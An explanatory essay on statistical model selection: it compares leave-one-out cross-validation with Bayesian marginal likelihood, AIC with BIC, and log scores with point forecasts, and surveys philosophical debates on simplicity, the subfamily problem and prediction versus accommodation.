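*Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simulation to distinguish finding the best predictor from finding the true model. A program rolls a 100-sided die up to 10,000 times. One model gives every face a probability of 1/100. The other learns the probability of each face from the rolls, so it has 99 free parameters. The post first compares the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, using maximum likelihood to estimate the second model's probabilities.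 It then compares them by marginal likelihood, using a prior for the second model that treats all sets of probabilities as equally likely.

When the die is loaded so that half its faces have probability 1/200 each and the other half 3/200 each, both scores favour the flexible model. By 10,000 rolls, its expected lead is more than 1,100 log units on either score.

The scores differ when the die is fair. By marginal likelihood, the flexible model trails by about 78 log units after 1,000 rolls and 187 after 10,000, and it keeps falling further behind. By leave-one-out it trails by about 50, however long the rolling goes on. (The post expects this gap to average roughly zero, which is true per roll but not of the total.)

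The marginal likelihood counts the flexible model's losses from the first roll onwards, so its gap from the fair model grows with the logarithm of the number of rolls. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each of the N rolls from the other N − 1. When N is large, that is enough data for the flexible model to learn that the faces are equally likely, so the two models make almost the same predictions. The flexible model loses about 99/(2N) per roll, which adds up to 49.5 for any large N. This total leaves out the fair model's larger advantage when there are few earlier rolls to learn from.

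The models can still differ in what they imply about the die itself. People usually propose equal probabilities because they think the die is symmetric, which they could check with calipers. The flexible model implies nothing about the die's shape. The post's author once argued in a biology laboratory that if you can predict data, there is nothing left to understand about it, but later gave up that view because of cases like this. Equal frequencies are evidence of symmetry but don't prove it, because a lopsided die with a compensating weight inside could also roll fairly. No score based on rolls alone would reveal the difference.

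A model's lead under leave-one-out can stay bounded as data accumulate, which can mislead researchers who read it as the strength of the evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads n times in a row, and we compare a model that gives heads probability 1 with Laplace's rule. The first model's lead is n ln(1 + 1/n) by leave-one-out, which never exceeds 1. Its lead is ln(n + 1) by marginal likelihood, or 6.9 after 1,000 heads. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, use three examples to warn psychologists about the method's limits. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection”*, reply that these criticisms have little relevance to leave-one-out, which they consider a good method for comparing and criticising models.

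After 1,000 heads, Laplace's rule gives the next head a probability of 0.999, so a law that the coin always lands heads should have only a small lead in predicting the next toss. That lead is a poor measure of how strongly the tosses support the law.

### Consistency and efficiency

Leave-one-out would still choose the right model for the fair die, because a typical gap of 50 is far larger than its standard deviation of 7. A wrong choice is more likely when a model has only one or two superfluous parameters. AIC's chance of choosing the larger model then never shrinks, and leave-one-out behaves the same way in large samples. BIC's chance of doing so shrinks to zero, because its penalty grows with ln n.

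The table shows how often each criterion selects a coin model with an adjustable bias over a fair-coin model, as calculated with a normal approximation. In the last two columns, the coin's true probability of heads is 51%.

| Tosses | Fair coin, AIC | Fair coin, BIC | 51% coin, AIC | 51% coin, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.9% | 24% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.2% | 72% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |

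BIC is much more reliable than AIC at selecting the fair-coin model when the coin is fair, but at 10,000 tosses it often selects that model when the coin is slightly biased too. With the biased coin, a forecaster who uses the model chosen by BIC loses an average of 1.9 log units over the next 10,000 tosses, compared with 0.8 for AIC. With the fair coin, the average loss is 0.01 for BIC and 0.3 for AIC.

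*An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) defines the two aims. A procedure is consistent if the probability that it selects the best candidate goes to one as data accumulate. It is asymptotically loss efficient if the squared distance between its fitted means and the true means, divided by the same quantity for the best candidate, goes to one. If at least two correct candidates have a fixed number of parameters, AIC, Mallows's criterion and leave-one-out cross-validation tend to pick a model that is too large, while BIC is consistent. If no candidate is correct, AIC and leave-one-out are efficient under fairly general conditions, and BIC may not be.

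BIC can reject the true model when the number of parameters grows with the data. One of Shao's examples compares a single mean for all groups with a separate mean for each. Suppose there are 1,000 groups with two measurements each, and the noise variance is known to be 1. Separate means have an expected squared error of 0.5, since each averages two measurements. The single mean's error is the variance of the true group means. AIC selects separate means when that variance exceeds about 0.5, which is also when they predict better. BIC selects them only when it exceeds about 3.3. If the variance is 2, BIC selects the single mean, which is false and has four times the error. As the number of groups of this size grows, the probability that BIC selects the single mean goes to one.

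Holding out nearly all the data can make cross-validation consistent. Shao proved in 1993 that consistency requires the held-out share to approach one. With 100 tosses for training and 9,900 for testing, an unnecessary parameter lowers the total score by about 50 log units, so the score rarely favours it. But that score measures how well models trained on 100 tosses predict, and the modeller will use one trained on 10,000. The psychologist Navarro (2019) points out that a Bayesian form of cross-validation does not remove the inconsistency.

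Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that, in regression, no consistent criterion can also have the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error. In the coin example, BIC's threshold must keep rising for it to stop choosing the adjustable model when the coin is fair, so it misses larger and larger effects relative to the noise. Its worst-case loss over the next n tosses therefore grows with ln n, while AIC's stays below one log unit.

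### Better scores with worse answers

Even with unlimited test data, the log score only measures how close a model's predictions are to the true distribution of the data, and a researcher may want something else from the model. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model with the better log score leads to the wrong conclusion about a slope.

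They simulated 100 points around a line with a slope of 1. The scatter grew with x, but their Bayesian model assumed a constant scatter that was too small. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then took an accurate approximation to this posterior and widened it. The wider versions were worse approximations but had higher average log scores on 10,000 new points. The version with the highest score put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, which includes zero, so a researcher using it would not conclude that x and y are related.

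The extra uncertainty about the line made up for the missing scatter, so the predictions covered the new points better. A researcher who compares models by log score alone could mistake this improvement for a more accurate estimate of the slope. The same kind of error arose when Deshpande and colleagues used a standard approximation method to fit a line to data from a curve, although they had not deliberately widened the uncertainty. In the first example, letting the model estimate how the scatter changes with x would be a more direct remedy.

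A forecaster can also have a better log score but worse point forecasts. Suppose new observations are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A forecaster who predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has an average log score of −5.3. Another, who predicts a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, has a better score of −1.8, because the first is far too confident. But the second has a root-mean-square error of 1.41, compared with 1 for the first. Which forecast is better depends on whether the user needs a single number or reliable probabilities.

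Some high scores are useless for either purpose. A model that gives a probability density for whole-number data can put a narrow spike on each whole number. Its log score then rises without limit as the spikes narrow, even on held-out data. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem. They also cite a study in which topic models with better held-out scores could be harder for people to interpret.

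### Explaining and predicting

A false model can also predict better than the true one because it has fewer parameters to estimate. Suppose a quantity has a true mean of 0.2, and each measurement has a variance of 1. Estimating the mean from ten measurements gives an expected squared error of 0.1, while assuming the mean is zero gives a squared error of 0.04. The false assumption predicts better when there are fewer than 25 measurements.

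Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses the general form of this argument. The expected squared error of a prediction is

noise variance + bias² + variance of the estimate.

Bias is the error caused by giving a model the wrong form. A researcher who wants to explain something tries to minimise bias, while a forecaster tries to minimise the sum of squared bias and variance, even if that means accepting a false model. Theories also involve concepts, such as trust, that researchers can measure only imperfectly. The variables that best represent a theory may not be the ones that predict best.

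Prediction does not require causation either. The number of open umbrellas predicts how wet the pavement is, but closing them would not dry it. A model based on umbrellas could still do well on any amount of held-out data from ordinary days, because nobody on those days closes umbrellas to see what happens. An experiment in which people did would test a different prediction, about how closing umbrellas affects the pavement.

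Shmueli still sees a role for prediction in explanatory research. Predictive models can reveal patterns that a theory has missed, and they give explanatory models a benchmark by showing roughly how predictable an outcome is. Researchers seldom make this check. Of 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals between 1990 and 2006, 52 made predictive claims, and only seven of those built or tested predictive models properly.

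### Does predictive accuracy justify simplicity?

Philosophers had long struggled to explain why scientists should prefer simple theories without assuming that nature is simple. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed an answer based on Akaike's correction. If two models fit equally well, the one with fewer parameters has the higher estimated predictive accuracy. Forster and Sober extended the argument to famous choices in science, such as that between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy.

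John Norton considers this extension an overreach. In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, a chapter of his book *The Material Theory of Induction*, he accepts the argument for noisy data. If a bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on three days, "around 12:00" is a better hypothesis than a repeating cycle of those exact times. But the penalty follows from assumptions about how the data arose, none of which is about simplicity. The most important is that the true distribution is among those the model allows. The choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy did not depend mainly on random errors, so Akaike's result does not settle that choice.

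Leave-one-out cross-validation supports Norton's view of the penalty because it gives almost the same correction without counting parameters or preferring simple models. The two corrections can differ greatly when the model is false, which is another reason not to treat the number of parameters as a general measure of a model's merit.

Norton also argues that describing AIC in terms of predictive accuracy understates its purpose, which he says is to find the true distribution. He gives the example of archaeologists who map bone fragments to find out whether they came from one source or two. There may be no more fragments to predict, and the archaeologists want only the true distribution. A false account can also predict well, as the Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone did in correctly predicting that the seasons would return every year. But AIC can't always answer the archaeologists' question.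 If there was only one source, a model with two can represent the same distribution. AIC isn't guaranteed to reject that model even with unlimited data, so it can lead to the true distribution without identifying the simplest true account of it.

Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) answer Forster's criticisms of Bayesianism with another way to score models, minimum message length. It scores a model by the length of a message that states the model's parameters and then the data encoded with them. They argue that this method works in problems where AIC is undefined or inconsistent, and that it does better on small samples. Simple models often score better because their parameters take less space to state, but the result depends on the prior used to encode them.

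### The subfamily problem

Forster and Sober found a difficulty in their own proposal. AIC penalizes a model for each estimated parameter, so fixing the parameters after the fit appears to remove the penalty. In the running example, the straight line has three parameters and an AIC of 13.1. If the fitted line is treated as a model with no adjustable parameters, its AIC falls to 7.1, although its predictions are the same. The degree-nine polynomial would also have no penalty if its coefficients were filled in. Forster and Sober called this the subfamily problem, because any large family of curves contains smaller families, including families of just one curve.

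The calculation is wrong because the data determined which curve to freeze. Akaike's derivation corrects for that influence, which remains when a modeller relabels the estimates as constants. Huegerich objects to this leakage in predictive methods. His reply solves the problem but weakens the original argument, because if the right penalty depends on how someone arrived at a curve, it can't measure how simple the curve itself is.

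Some rival methods need no leakage. Huegerich adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to the dumbbell that has weighed 3 pounds each time. Suppose "thrine" means 3 pounds until 11 pm and 9 pounds afterwards. The method "predict thrine" has a perfect record all day. Huegerich answers that checking the clock has not yet affected any prediction, so the simpler method of predicting 3 deserves the credit for the record. A defender of "thrine" could reply that this depends on the language used to describe the method, because someone who learned "thrine" first would need a clock to define "three". Held-out scores can't settle this disagreement before 11 pm, because both methods make the same predictions until then.

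Huegerich's argument for trusting a successful method applies even if the method is not true. If some method can reliably predict outcomes of a certain kind, it must have succeeded so far, so the only known method with a perfect record is the only known candidate. If no method can, using that one does not reduce the chance of reliable prediction. A child who has seen spoons fall should expect the next one to fall, even though "spoons always fall" is false for a spoon tied to a large helium balloon.

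The argument is weaker when several methods have the same record but disagree about the next case. Huegerich then recommends testing them where they disagree before relying on any of them.

### Evidence predicted and evidence accommodated

Scientists are often more impressed by a theory that predicted a result than by one built to fit it, or to "accommodate" it, as philosophers say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), predictivism is usually understood as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it.

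*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) distinguishes three versions of predictivism. Naive predictivism holds that only predicted evidence counts. On this view, a theory with many successful predictions would, absurdly, lose all its support if scientists revised it to fit one more observation, even if it still fitted all the others. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself, which would make a theory's support depend on its history for no clear reason. Weak predictivism holds only that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method for constructing theories.

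Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify that merit as protection against overfitting. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against this risk. Suppose a stranger doesn't say how they found a curve that fits all ten points of the running example. The curve could be overfitted. If the stranger had published it after seeing only nine points, a good prediction of the tenth would be reassuring. The straight line would pass that test, but a polynomial through all nine points would fail it badly.

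If the stranger explains the method, however, anyone can test it by leaving out each data point in turn and predicting that point from the rest. Whether the stranger made a prediction then matters much less. This supports Hitchcock and Sober's account over strong predictivism, because accommodation with a tested safeguard can be as trustworthy as prediction.

Their account covers only part of the dispute. Astronomers knew about the shift in Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed general relativity, but philosophers often count it as a prediction of the theory because it seemingly played no role in the theory's construction. The theory had no adjustable number to tune to the shift, so if this success was especially impressive, overfitting in the statistical sense is unlikely to explain why. Other weak predictivists offer different explanations. Marc Lange, for example, argues that a theory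 built to fit known facts is more likely to be an arbitrary collection of claims.

A successful prediction is also weaker evidence when many people have made predictions. If people remember only the one theory out of 100 that succeeded, its success may be luck, as with the best of many classifiers.

Dellsén argues that accommodation also has an advantage. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to invent or alter data to make it appear true, whereas one who forms a theory after seeing the data can fit the theory to them. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön fabricated semiconductor results that agreed with accepted theories. Self-deception can also produce false results. In 1903 René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing its effects, but N-rays did not exist.

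The size of this advantage depends on how much more likely predicted data are to be false. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. If the data have a 95% chance of being accurate, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.775. If fraud or self-deception lowers that chance to 85%, the probability falls to 0.725. Dellsén accepts that prediction may have larger advantages in the same case. The risk he describes would also largely disappear if an independent person collected the outcomes and kept them hidden, as some competitions do with their test answers.

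### Is parsimony only a by-product?

If scientists value simple models because they predict well, that preference should weaken when complex models predict better. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* to challenge the principle that scientists should prefer simple explanations. They note that criteria such as AIC are arguably meant mainly to estimate predictive accuracy, and that their preference for simpler models is an automatic by-product.

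They also distinguish two meanings of parsimony. A model can be parsimonious because it has few components, such as causes or mechanisms, or because it is compatible with few patterns of data. Only the second kind of parsimony bears directly on overfitting. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, is parsimonious only in this second sense, because it has many components but makes extremely precise predictions.

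A simplifying assumption helps prediction only if it is close enough to the truth. Assuming that an untested drug has no effect until there is evidence of one may be sensible, because most such drugs do not work. For aspirin, which has well-known effects on the body, a model that allows several side effects may predict better. Double descent also weakens the traditional case against models with many parameters, although the method used to fit them may implicitly favor simple solutions.

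Leaving components out of a model can do more harm when the aim is explanation than when it is prediction. Dubova and colleagues cite an analysis of LEGO sets in which the estimated relationship between a set's price and the minimum age on its box was positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model included variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. A model with only the age could still predict the prices of similar sets usefully, but its coefficient would not show how price depends on age among sets of the same size.

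A false model can also lead researchers to collect the wrong data. Dubova and colleagues describe a simulation in which artificial scientists had models of the wrong form and improved them step by step. Some used their current models to choose experiments, for example to test a theory or to decide between two rival models. Others chose experiments at random and ended up with more informative models that predicted better. The simulation is less relevant to fields whose models are already close to the truth, where a well-chosen experiment could be far more useful than a random one.
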